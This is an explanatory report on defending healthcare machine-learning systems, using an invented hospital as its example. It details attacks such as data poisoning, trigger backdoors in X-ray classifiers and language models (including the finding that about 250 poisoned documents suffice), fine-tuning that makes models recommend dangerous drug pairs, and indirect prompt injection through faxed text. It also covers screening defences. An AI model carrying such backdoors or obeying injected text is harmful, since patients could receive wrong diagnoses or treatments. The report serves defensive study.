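# Securing machine-learning systems in healthcare: training data, model weights and live inputs

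## What an attacker can reach in a clinical machine-learning system

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a model that spots pneumonia on a chest X-ray, developers run a training procedure over many thousands of X-rays labelled with diagnoses. The procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model's answers mostly match the diagnoses. Hospitals use such models to flag findings on scans and to predict which patients will deteriorate. They also use large language models, which learn from text and produce text, to draft notes and summarise records.

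A hospital that runs a model still needs all its existing protections, such as passwords, encrypted disks, separate networks and software updates. But a model also brings assets that ordinary hospital software does not have: training data that determine its behaviour, a weight file that stores that behaviour, and live inputs that can steer it. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint guide by security agencies from four countries with the US National Security Agency as first author, explains that a model learns how to make decisions from its data, so anyone able to tamper with the data can change how the model decides.

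### An example hospital

Calder Point Hospital does not exist. It is an invented example, an American hospital with two machine-learning systems.

Calder Point's radiology department bought a chest X-ray classifier from a vendor. The software takes an image and returns a probability for each of several findings, such as a collapsed lung or a suspicious nodule. The vendor periodically retrains it on newer images, including some from Calder Point, and ships the new weights as an update.

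The hospital's IT team runs the other system, a language model with 7 billion parameters, or weights. The team downloaded the model from a public site, fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the hospital's clinical notes, and now uses it to summarise patient records before appointments. Those records include anything other practices send by fax. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the model's weight file is about 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap USB stick.

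### From data collection to a live prediction

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks written for the US standards institute NIST, divides a model's life into training and deployment. A finer division helps to show who can reach which parts of the system.

Scanners send images to the hospital's picture archive, and radiologists write reports on them. The vendor pools images and reports from many hospitals and turns the reports into labels such as "nodule" or "no finding". For the summariser, Calder Point's team exports old notes from the electronic health record. The vendor trains the classifier on its own machines, while the summariser is trained on the hospital's. Much of the training code comes from open-source libraries. The summariser also inherits whatever is in the base model the team downloaded, and nobody at Calder Point has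 seen the data that model was trained on.

Training produces files containing the model's weights, its configuration and, for a language model, the tokenizer that splits text into the pieces the model processes. Staff copy the files to storage, load them onto a server, connect the server to the picture archive or the health record, and check the model's accuracy before clinicians rely on it. The model then takes in each new X-ray or record and returns a prediction or summary.

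| Stage | Asset | Who holds it | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Labelled X-rays; clinical notes | Vendor and contributing hospitals; Calder Point | People who label images, archive administrators, anyone who writes in the health record |
| Training | Training code, libraries, downloaded base model | Vendor; Calder Point's IT team | Engineers, maintainers of open-source libraries, publisher of the base model |
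| Storage | Weight files and configuration | Vendor, then Calder Point, plus backups at both | Anyone with write access to the storage or to the update server |
| Deployment | The running model, its settings and instructions | Calder Point | Server administrators; the vendor, through updates |
| Live prediction | Incoming images, records and faxes; the outputs | Calder Point | Scanner operators, intruders on the network, patients, outside practices |

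Calder Point holds most of the summariser's pipeline but only the last part of the classifier's. US law partly makes up for this. HHS, the US health department, explains in its summary of the HIPAA Security Rule that a vendor handling electronic patient data on a hospital's behalf (a "business associate") is directly responsible for the same safeguards as the hospital. But the FDA accepts in its 2025 draft guidance for device makers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, that a manufacturer cannot completely control the places where its devices run.

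More people can alter the items lower in the table. Only a few engineers can rewrite the weights, whereas anyone with the fax number can send text to the summariser.

If a model is retrained on data collected during use, tampering with its live inputs can also corrupt its training data. An X-ray that the classifier processes this month may be in the vendor's training set next year. Vassilev and colleagues describe real poisoning incidents against a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In each case, the attackers submitted their samples after the system's release, expecting later updates to incorporate them. The NSA guide recommends that new data and user feedback meet the same security standards as the original training data, and that developers repeat validation each time they incorporate such data into the model.

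### Three aims and four tools

Security engineers group what they protect under three aims, which the Security Rule also uses. To paraphrase HHS, confidentiality means that no unauthorised person or process gets the data, integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed it without authority, and availability means that an authorised person can reach and use it on demand.

For a model, confidentiality covers the weights and the patient records in the training set. Availability fails when the classifier is down or when someone floods it with inputs designed to slow it. Integrity is harder to apply to a model. A patient record has integrity if nobody has changed it, but Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation of a model by its outcome: an attacker forces the system to work against its purpose and give the answers the attacker wants. An attacker can do this by changing an X-ray,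 without altering any file the vendor shipped. Much of the difficulty of protecting clinical models comes from the difference between these two meanings of integrity.

Four tools do most of the everyday work.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Hospitals encrypt stored files, typically with the AES-256 standard, and use the TLS protocol to encrypt data sent over a network. Keeping data encrypted in memory during a computation takes special hardware.

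A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing one weight out of 7 billion gives a completely different hash, so Calder Point can check a downloaded model by comparing its hash with the one on the publisher's site. The check won't detect a swapped file if the intruder also replaced the published hash, which anyone able to swap the file on that site could probably do.

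A digital signature deals with that problem. The vendor hashes the file and signs the hash with a private key it keeps secret. The hospital checks the signature against the file it received, using the matching public key, which it got earlier by a separate route. An intruder without the private key cannot make a signature that passes this check.

Access control is the rules for who may read, change or run something, and the systems that enforce them. At Calder Point, it should let a radiologist send an image to the classifier but not copy the classifier's weights.

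All four tools protect data and files from people without permission, but none of them examines what a model has learned. If someone slipped bad images into the training set before the vendor signed the weights, the signature would still be valid. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but nobody has comparable proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use. Developers adopt most defences specific to machine learning because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

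### The attacks

Some attacks work on stored data and files.

- Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry Cybersecurity* (2023), a paper from an American coalition of healthcare providers, manufacturers and insurers, has the example of an attacker who mixes scans showing cancer into the images meant to teach a model what a negative result looks like. The model then gives patients with tumours a negative result. If the model misbehaves only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, the hidden behaviour is a backdoor. To use one, the attacker normally has to reach the live input as well as the training data.
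- Weight tampering means changing the model's learned numbers directly. Researchers usually call it model poisoning.
- Theft of the weight file is plain copying. The thief can then run and study the model in private.

The remaining attacks need no access to stored files. An attacker may need only an ordinary login or a way to get an image or document into the system.

- Extraction by query means sending a model many inputs, recording the answers, and using them to rebuild the model or train a substitute that behaves much like it.
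- Prompt injection is text or image content that makes a language model depart from its assigned task. It is possible because the software joins the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted material into a single prompt. The injection is indirect when it arrives inside material that the model processes, such as a referral letter.
- Evasion means altering an input so that a classifier gets it wrong, often by a change too small for a person to see. It is on the FDA's list of AI threats, along with data poisoning and model theft.

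An attacker can combine these. Vassilev and colleagues observe that extraction is often a step towards another attack. Someone with a good copy of Calder Point's classifier, for example, can work out at leisure which changes to an X-ray fool the copy, then try them on the real one. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's 2023 paper lists the possible attackers as hostile states, competitors, criminals after personal data, and insiders looking for profit.

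### What healthcare changes

None of these attacks is peculiar to medicine, but several things about hospitals make them harder to handle.

Model weights may contain traces of patient records, because a language model can memorise parts of its training text and reproduce them later. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), the coalition's fuller and more recent advice, raises this concern about models fine-tuned on clinical data. Calder Point should therefore treat its 14-gigabyte weights file as if it held patient notes. More careful training will not necessarily remove the risk, since Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a model has to memorise some training labels to get close to the best possible accuracy.

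A model can also leak private information without reproducing any text. An attacker who establishes that a particular person's record was in the training set of a rare-disease study learns that person's diagnosis. If a patient asks Calder Point to delete her data, the hospital can remove her notes from the database, but removing their influence from the trained weights is difficult and, in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's view, may be infeasible. The law was unsettled in 2023, when the council wrote its earlier paper. The council knew of no ruling that a model is itself protected health information, but it thought that training on such information probably brings the model's data pipeline under HIPAA.

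Wrong outputs caused by an attack can also pass for ordinary clinical error, since radiologists and untampered classifiers both miss nodules. Accuracy also slips without an attack as patients and equipment change, which engineers call drift. The 2023 paper warns that a hospital without clear performance measures will struggle to tell drift from an attack. The incident template in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's 2026 guide gives examples of a model failure and of data poisoning that would both look like declining performance on the ward. The model failure is a sepsis predictor whose sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) drops from 0.85 to 0.60, and the poisoning is a corrupted laboratory feed that makes a diagnostic model less accurate.

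Clinicians may not notice a change. The FDA expects users to be less likely to spot one when the process is highly automated, or when the output is a prognosis and a different clinician sees the patient later. Tampering with Calder Point's summariser is also hard to recognise because language models produce fluent falsehoods even without an attack. A summary that omits a drug allergy because of hidden text in a fax looks the same as one that omits it by chance.

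Clinical work routinely takes in faxes, outside records and patient messages whose contents the hospital does not control. Many organisations can refuse documents from strangers, but a hospital that turned away referral letters would put patients at risk. The Health Sector Coordinating Council therefore considers indirect prompt injection particularly dangerous in healthcare.

Hospital devices stay in use for years, sometimes after maintenance has ended. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's 2023 paper lists the end of a manufacturer's support as a threat source, along with missed patches and firmware updates. Hospitals also keep old models, partly so that investigators can reconstruct what a model did. The 2026 guide recommends keeping every deployed version for this purpose. It also recommends keeping the training data behind clinical models for at least as long as a patient can sue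 for malpractice, or for the FDA's retention period if that is longer. These archives give an attacker more model weights and patient records to steal.

Finally, changing a model can undo its clinical validation, the testing that showed it was accurate enough to use on patients. Retraining can change a model's answers in ways that staff do not notice immediately. The Health Sector Coordinating Council therefore puts retraining under stricter change control than a routine software patch. It asks hospitals to retest the new version on data that resemble their current patients, compare it with the version it replaces, and halt deployment if any measure gets materially worse. This limits how fast a hospital can respond to an attack. Suppose Calder Point learns that someone poisoned its classifier's training data. The vendor could clean the data and retrain overnight, but nobody would have validated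 the new model. Going back to an earlier version is quicker, provided that the hospital kept a copy from before the poisoning.

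## How poisoned training data changes a medical model

Training adjusts a model to minimize the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on its training examples. For a classifier, the usual loss on one image is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the image's recorded label.

Suppose Calder Point's vendor is partway through training the X-ray classifier. The model gives a probability of 95% to the correct label, "pneumonia", on one X-ray, so the loss is about 0.05 and the weights hardly change. The next X-ray also shows pneumonia, but someone has changed its label to "normal". The model gives "normal" a probability of 1%, so the loss is about 4.6. The correction to the model's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label, so the correction is about twenty times as large for the mislabelled X-ray as for the first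 one.

Training combines these pushes over the whole dataset, so the effect of a mislabelled X-ray depends on the other images. If it looks like any other pneumonia X-ray, thousands of correctly labelled images push the opposite way and mostly cancel its effect. If it carries a mark that appears on no clean image, the model can reduce its loss by learning that the mark means "normal", without increasing its loss on the clean images. An attacker can therefore create a backdoor with very few examples.

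An attacker can poison a medical model's training data with wrong labels, or with wrong answers to a language model's training questions, so that the model errs on a whole class of ordinary cases. A backdoor causes errors only when the input contains its trigger. An attacker can also plant false facts in the text that a language model learns from, such as articles claiming that a useful drug does not work. False claims about an obscure drug are probably more effective than false claims about high blood pressure, because the training data contains less true text to counteract them.

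An attacker can plant a backdoor without making any labels wrong. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) distinguishes "dirty-label" attacks, which change the labels, from "clean-label" attacks, which alter the images and leave the labels correct. A radiologist can catch a dirty-label attack by rechecking the labels, but this check won't reveal a clean-label attack.

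### Who could insert the examples

Almost anyone who publishes online is a potential source of training data for a language model, because developers train base models, such as the one behind Calder Point's summariser, largely on public text, much of it scraped from the web. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied The Pile, a popular training collection with 22 parts. They classed seven of the parts, including raw web pages and YouTube subtitles, as open to false text from outsiders. They classed PubMed's medical papers and Wikipedia as stable, but concede that vandalism of less popular Wikipedia articles may escape notice. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of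 Wikipedia's text.

Hospital staff who enter data could add poisoned records during ordinary work, without access to the model's code or the training servers. The staff listed in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) are radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who document in the health record, data analysts and research coordinators.

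When hospitals pool their data, one of them can poison the model they all use. Abtahi gives the example of 50 institutions, one of which adds 250 poisoned samples to its 20,000 legitimate ones. The poisoned samples make up a little over 1% of that hospital's contribution but only about 0.025% of the pool, so they are much harder to spot in the pooled data alone.

Attacks through suppliers have the widest reach. Abtahi describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker inside a vendor adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples to the training data of a medical base model, and 50 to 200 hospitals inherit the backdoor when they fine-tune it. Developers also often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this is.

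In one of Abtahi's scenarios, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to book appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories. AI scribes, which write notes from conversations, record the false histories, and the hospital later trains a model on them. Abtahi estimates that the attack would cost $20,000 to $200,000, but has low confidence in the scenario, which has no precedent.

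### False facts in a language model's reading

Alber and colleagues tested whether false articles in The Pile would make a language model write harmful medical text. They picked 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these topics. The team used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write 150,000 false articles in a day.

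Alber and colleagues then trained seven models from scratch, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens (pieces of text). One model had clean data. In the data for each of the other six, false articles about one of the three fields made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. The researchers mixed the articles straight into the training data instead of publishing them online for a web crawler to collect. The experiment measures the damage false text does once it is in the training data, but provides little evidence of how easily an outsider could put it there.

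To judge harm, the researchers had each model complete short openings about a condition's symptoms, risks, treatment or diagnosis. They then reviewed hundreds of passages from the poisoned and clean models by hand. The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the attacked topics and also, according to TechSpot, about medical topics that weren't attacked.

The team then looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that still did harm, this time using false claims about vaccines. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The token count is consistent with the larger of the team's two models, which had 4 billion parameters.

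That well-known result rests on limited evidence. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, gives a P value of 0.038, which means that if the poison had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about four times in a hundred. Carew also points out that the team used only one training dataset. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same dose. This is the total share, while the 4.8% is an increase, so the two figures need not conflict.

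Alber and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 0.001% of the training data for Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, with 40,000 articles costing under $100. Llama 2 learned from 2 trillion tokens, so 0.001% is 20 million tokens. The estimate is an extrapolation, because the team attacked only their own small models. An account by NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of them work, gives the mistaken impression that they poisoned GPT-4 and Llama 2.

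Standard tests did not reveal the damage, as the poisoned models matched the clean ones on five medical benchmarks (MedQA, PubMedQA, MedMCQA and two medical sections of a general test called MMLU). All five offer a fixed set of answers, and the researchers counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. A model can pass such a test and still write falsehoods about vaccines in free text, particularly if few of the questions concern vaccines. The models' small size may also explain the matching scores. A model with 1.3 billion parameters is probably not much better than guessing at medical exams, so poisoning had little exam knowledge to destroy.

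TechSpot reports that neither instruction tuning (further training on how to follow requests) nor changes to the prompt repaired the models. A checker that compares the model's output with a database of medical facts was more successful.

### Wrong answers in fine-tuning data

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, attacked much stronger models at a later stage of training. They used 1,000 discharge notes for training and 200 for testing, all from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive-care records. For each note, the models had to advise on COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe medication and choose diagnostic tests. They prepared a normal answer and a harmful one for every task. The harmful answers were arguments against the vaccine, prescriptions that added ibuprofen and the blood thinner warfarin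 (which together can cause serious bleeding), or orders for scans the patient did not need.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on the normal answers and another on the harmful ones. For four of the eight models, the table shows the share of test notes for which each copy made the recommendation.

| Model | Vaccine: normal / poisoned | Dangerous drug pair: normal / poisoned | MRI scan: normal / poisoned |
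|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% / 20.4% | 0.5% / 60.2% | 45.5% / 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 77.1% | 21.9% / 85.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 100% / 12.9% | 5.5% / 94.5% | 46.8% / 98.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 95.0% / 1.5% | 1.5% / 91.0% | 23.9% / 90.6% |

The smallest model in the table is the same size as Calder Point's summariser. Newer models did no better than older ones, and Llama 3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama 2 models.

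These attacks had no trigger, so the poisoned models misbehaved on ordinary notes. A hospital would probably notice a model that ordered an MRI for nearly everyone. Individual harmful answers are harder to catch because the models also wrote plausible reasons for them. Yang and colleagues found that the models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and suggested MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

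The figures in the table come from training sets in which every answer was harmful. This fits the attack Yang and colleagues had in mind, in which someone fine-tunes a model and passes the altered weights to others. It is much less like a technician adding a few bad records to a hospital's archive. When the researchers mixed harmful and normal answers, the damage grew with the share of harmful ones. For CT scans and X-rays it levelled off at about 75%, and for vaccines and ultrasound it kept growing beyond that. They conclude that corrupting a model on complex medical tasks takes more poisoned data than on the simpler tasks in earlier research.

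Yang and colleagues consider GPT-4o's benchmark scores to be on the same level with and without poisoning, which is fair for most comparisons. On MedQA, the copy trained to order needless tests scored 81.5%, slightly above the 80.2% of its counterpart trained on clean data. But on MedMCQA, the anti-vaccine copy scored 69.9% against its clean counterpart's 73.6%, a gap of more than three standard errors and too large to put down to chance. Poisoning evidently can affect a benchmark score, but a hospital would struggle to detect it this way because it has no clean counterpart for comparison and a score of 69.9% does not look suspicious by itself.

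### A backdoor in chest X-rays

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) planted a backdoor in a pneumonia classifier to test ways of finding it. The training set was PneumoniaMNIST, a public collection of 4,708 chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Tamang added a small bright square to a corner of some pneumonia images and changed their labels to "normal".

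Poisoning 1% of the training set, about 47 images, was enough for the attack to work. When Tamang put the square on new pneumonia images, the poisoned model called 98.9% of them normal, averaged over five training runs, compared with 2.9% for a model trained on clean data. On images without the square, the poisoned model was right 86.9% of the time and the clean one 86.6%, so the poisoned model would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. At 10% poisoning the attack worked every time, but average accuracy on images without the square fell to 75.6% and varied widely between runs, which might expose the attack.

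These results come from thumbnail images and a small network, and a vendor's full-size classifier might behave differently. A backdoor trigger can also be subtler than a white square. Tamang cites earlier work by Feng and colleagues, who hid triggers in the frequency patterns of medical images and tested them on skin lesions, kidney tumours and endoscopy.

### Proportion or absolute number

The poisoning rate is the share of a training set that an attacker controls. Researchers used to assume that an attack must reach a certain poisoning rate to work, which would make larger datasets safer because the attacker would have to insert more poisoned data. If the required rate were 0.1%, an attacker would need 1,000 poisoned images in a dataset of one million and 10,000 in a dataset of ten million.

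Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption on language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text, as is usual. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

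The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

For images, the same calculation gives 250 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.025%. A reviewer who drew 1,000 of the million images at random would have only a 22% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image, and would still have to recognise it as poisoned. In a set of 10,000 images, the same 250 would make up 2.5%.

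Abtahi attributes the effect to repetition. Developers typically pass over their data three to five times, so the model processes 250 poisoned samples a total of 750 to 1,250 times, however much clean data there is. Souly and colleagues have some evidence for this kind of explanation. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same training step, and they suspect that it requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

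Souly and colleagues ran fine-tuning experiments that are closer to what a hospital does. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If Calder Point's fine-tuning works the same way, adding more clean notes would not protect the summariser from a backdoor.

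The number of poisoned examples an attack needs evidently depends on the task, the model and the trigger, so it will not always be 250. Tamang achieved a success rate of 98.9% with 47 poisoned X-rays, while 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, gave 91.7%. Tamang did not vary the size of either dataset, so the experiment does not show whether the number or the proportion of poisoned examples matters for medical images. *Poisoning the Genome* describes a similar trigger attack on a small model of DNA sequences, which suggests that backdoors of this kind are not confined to ordinary text.

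The finding that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough, whatever the size of the training set, is also about triggers. Clean data contradict false facts and wrong answers but not triggers, which may be why Yang and colleagues needed so much poison. Their experiment cannot show whether the number or the proportion of poisoned notes matters, because the training set stayed at about 1,000 notes. Alber and colleagues assumed that proportion matters when they scaled the 2,000 articles up to 40,000 in their estimate for Llama 2. If false facts behaved like triggers, 2,000 would be enough for the larger model too.

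Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than producing gibberish. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

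Anthropic also argues that the finding gives attackers little help, because their main difficulty was getting material into the training set, not producing enough of it. That is reasonable for an outsider with a website, but less reassuring for a hospital, where a technician or partner institution that supplies the data already has that access.

### From experiments to hospitals

Abtahi's study is the most direct attempt to apply such results to hospitals. It combines evidence from 41 security studies with eight hypothetical attacks, which deserve different amounts of trust.

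In experiments, attacks using 100 to 500 poisoned samples have succeeded roughly 60% to 95% of the time. Most of these experiments were laboratory tests on general benchmarks. The figures for X-ray and pathology models, for instance, come largely from tests on everyday photographs, with some medical images included.

The estimate that hospitals would take 6 to 12 months to detect an attack has a weaker basis. Abtahi explains that the detection times come from expert judgement, but later in the article lists them among the things that "empirical findings demonstrate". Nobody has measured how long a hospital takes to discover a poisoned model. Abtahi has medium confidence in five of the eight scenarios and low confidence in the other three.

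One of Abtahi's main examples also goes beyond what the experiments tested. In this example, 250 poisoned images in a million cause a radiology model to miss early lung cancers in particular demographic groups. The attacker would not have to tamper with live X-rays, since the patient's own characteristics would be the trigger. But the training set would presumably contain many correctly labelled cancers from the same groups, and these would counteract the poisoned images in a way that clean images do not when the trigger is an artificial mark. The attack might still work, but it could require well over 250 poisoned images.

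None of these studies documents the poisoning of a clinical model in use. The experimenters all poisoned their own models, and Abtahi describes the scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. The real attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe were all on systems outside medicine. This lack of documented cases is weak evidence that hospitals are safe, because staff can mistake poisoning for drift, and a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears.

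## Defences for training data

Fifty poisoned X-rays are hard to spot in an archive of 100,000, but if the hospital has recorded who supplied each image, it can find all 50 once it has a reason to suspect the technician who added them. The NSA guide recommends keeping this history, known as provenance, in a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but nobody can change an old one undetected. A permanent edit to a single item, such as cropping an X-ray, is recorded as a new entry that notes what changed. If the vendor later discards a bad X-ray, it can use the entries to find the cropped and flipped copies too.

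The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced the NSA guide on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*. The notice encourages operators of critical infrastructure, which in the United States includes hospitals, to review the guide.

### Access limits and signed versions

Access limits reduce the number of people who can change training data. Calder Point could let technicians add images to the clinical archive as usual but require a second person to approve each export to a training set. Such limits won't stop the insiders in Abtahi's scenarios, who enter false data while doing their normal work.

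Once the hospital has assembled a dataset, it can hash the data and sign the hash. The NSA guide recommends signing the original version and having whoever makes a later revision sign that revision. A single hash of the whole dataset shows that something has changed, and a separate hash for each record also shows which records changed.

Suppose Calder Point exports 20,000 clinical notes on Monday and hashes them on Tuesday. If someone alters a note on Wednesday, its hash no longer matches and the training software can stop. If someone altered the note on Sunday, Tuesday's hash was computed from the altered text and will match at every later check. A matching hash proves that the note has not changed since Tuesday, but is not evidence that it was accurate then.

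Hashing earlier, for instance when the clinician finalises the note, leaves less time for tampering before the hash is made. But the hash check will still pass if the clinician typed something false.

The NSA guide therefore also recommends that organisations check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and that they not store anything suspicious. It suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier can honestly sign it without checking thoroughly. The guide advises caution with any base model that comes without assurances about its training data, which probably includes the one Calder Point downloaded.

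### Screening for outliers and backdoors

A vendor can look for poison that was in the data before it was hashed by checking for examples that differ from others with the same label. Comparing the raw images does not work well, because two ordinary X-rays differ from each other far more than an X-ray differs from a copy of itself with a white square in the corner.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a seven-step defence that compares training images after a neural network has processed them.

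1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the images with one label, such as "normal". For each image x, record the numbers that one of the network's later layers computes from it. This list of numbers, R(x), is the image's representation.
3. Average the representations and subtract the average from each one.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most (their top singular vector).
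5. Give each image the score ((R(x) − average) · v)², which measures how far it lies from the average in that direction.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores. If at most 40 images could be poisoned, remove 60, or one and a half times as many.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The method works because the trigger predicts the label so reliably that the network learns to amplify it. By the later layers, the network's representations of poisoned images have separated from those of clean ones.

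Tran and colleagues also proved that the method separates nearly all of a label's poisoned images from its clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/p. Here p is the share of the label's images that are poisoned, and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. To meet this condition, the averages have to be about 11σ apart when p = 5% and about 24σ apart when p = 1%. The condition is harder to meet when fewer images are poisoned, though the method can still succeed with less separation.

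In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 250 poisoned images made the network misclassify more than 90% of images with the trigger. After screening and retraining, that rate was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

With an allowance of 250 poisoned images, the screening deletes 375 images from every label, even if none of them are poisoned. In a medical dataset, the clean images it deletes could well come from unusual patients, such as children or people with implants, whom the model already handles least well. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector for uneven datasets, makes the related criticism that existing defences implicitly assume a balanced training set, which is rare in practice.

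A careful attacker can also avoid detection. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack whose poisoned images have much the same representations as clean images of the target class. The researchers put 100 poisoned images in a class of 800 and ran the spectral method on that class alone, which made detection easier. The method flagged 135 images in each test. In most tests none of them was poisoned, and in the best one it found almost half of the poisoned images.

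*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* covers a later version of the original method that first rescales the representations, which exposes some poison that the standard calculation misses. The survey also describes Anti-Backdoor Learning, which changes the training procedure. Networks often learn a trigger sooner than the real task, so this method picks out the examples with unusually low loss early in training and later makes the network unlearn them.

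These defences all require access to the training data. Tamang assumes a defender who has the trained model and the full training set but doesn't know the trigger, the target label or the poisoning rate. The vendor of Calder Point's classifier is in that position, but Calder Point receives only the finished software, so the most it can do is ask what screening the vendor ran.

For the summariser, the hospital has the fine-tuning notes and could screen them itself, but recent results for text are discouraging. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones from a collection of mathematics problems. They tried three anomaly detectors on the questions, the answers and both together, with each detector set to flag 2% of the examples. Most combinations found no poison at all. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 and missed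 most of it. (F1 combines the share of poison that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.)

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) concluded that poisoning can survive defences even when the defenders know the exact attack and its target. One of the defences it tested was a classifier trained on labelled samples of clean and poisoned data, which discarded everything it did not consider clean. A clean screening report on Calder Point's notes would therefore be weak evidence that they contain no poison.

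### Comparing versions and starting again

The usual comparison of a model's old and new versions after retraining can also reveal poisoning if both run on the same fixed set of cases. The vendor should keep these cases out of the training data and away from the people who supply that data.

The comparison has to cover patient subgroups as well as the total. Suppose the fixed set has 1,000 X-rays showing pneumonia, 50 of them from patients over 85. The old version detects 900, including 45 of the 50. The new version detects 880, including only 25 of the 50. Overall sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 88%, which looks like ordinary variation between training runs, but for the oldest patients it has fallen from 90% to 50%. The method is less reliable for small subgroups, because a few X-rays can change the result. Here each of the 50 accounts for two percentage points, so a fall of four or six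 points would be weak evidence of a real change.

Abtahi suggests running the current version of a model and the previous two on a fixed set of cases and having radiologists review those where the versions disagree, particularly when the disagreements cluster in one demographic group. This could reveal poisoning that harms a whole class of patients. It would not reveal a backdoor with an artificial trigger, because none of the fixed cases contains it. It also would not help if the oldest of the three versions was already poisoned.

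If the vendor finds poison, it can go back to a dataset from before the poisoning, add whatever later data it still trusts, and retrain. Tran and colleagues start the new network from random weights, so nothing the poisoned one learned carries over. For the summariser, starting again means going back to the downloaded base model and repeating the fine-tuning. If the base model is poisoned, Calder Point needs a different one.

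The signed dataset versions and source records make this practical. Without them, the vendor cannot tell which version came before the technician's first bad image and may have to discard years of data to be safe. Even with them, someone has to decide which version was good, because the hashes don't show that.

### When other hospitals keep the data

In federated learning, a coordinator sends the current model to several hospitals. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and sends back an update, a list of proposed changes to the weights. The coordinator combines the updates, applies the result to the model and starts the next round. The patient records never leave the hospitals, so the coordinator sees only the updates and cannot check labels, trace a suspicious image or compute spectral scores for the combined dataset.

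The usual way to combine the hospitals' updates is to take their mean. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two alternatives that resist bad updates. In engineering, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything. For a single weight, let the m hospitals propose the changes x₁, x₂, …, xₘ.

- Mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ) / m.
- Median = the middle value after sorting, or the average of the middle two if m is even.
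- Trimmed mean = (sum of the values left after removing the largest and smallest fraction β) / ((1 − 2β)m).

The coordinator repeats the calculation separately for every weight in the model.

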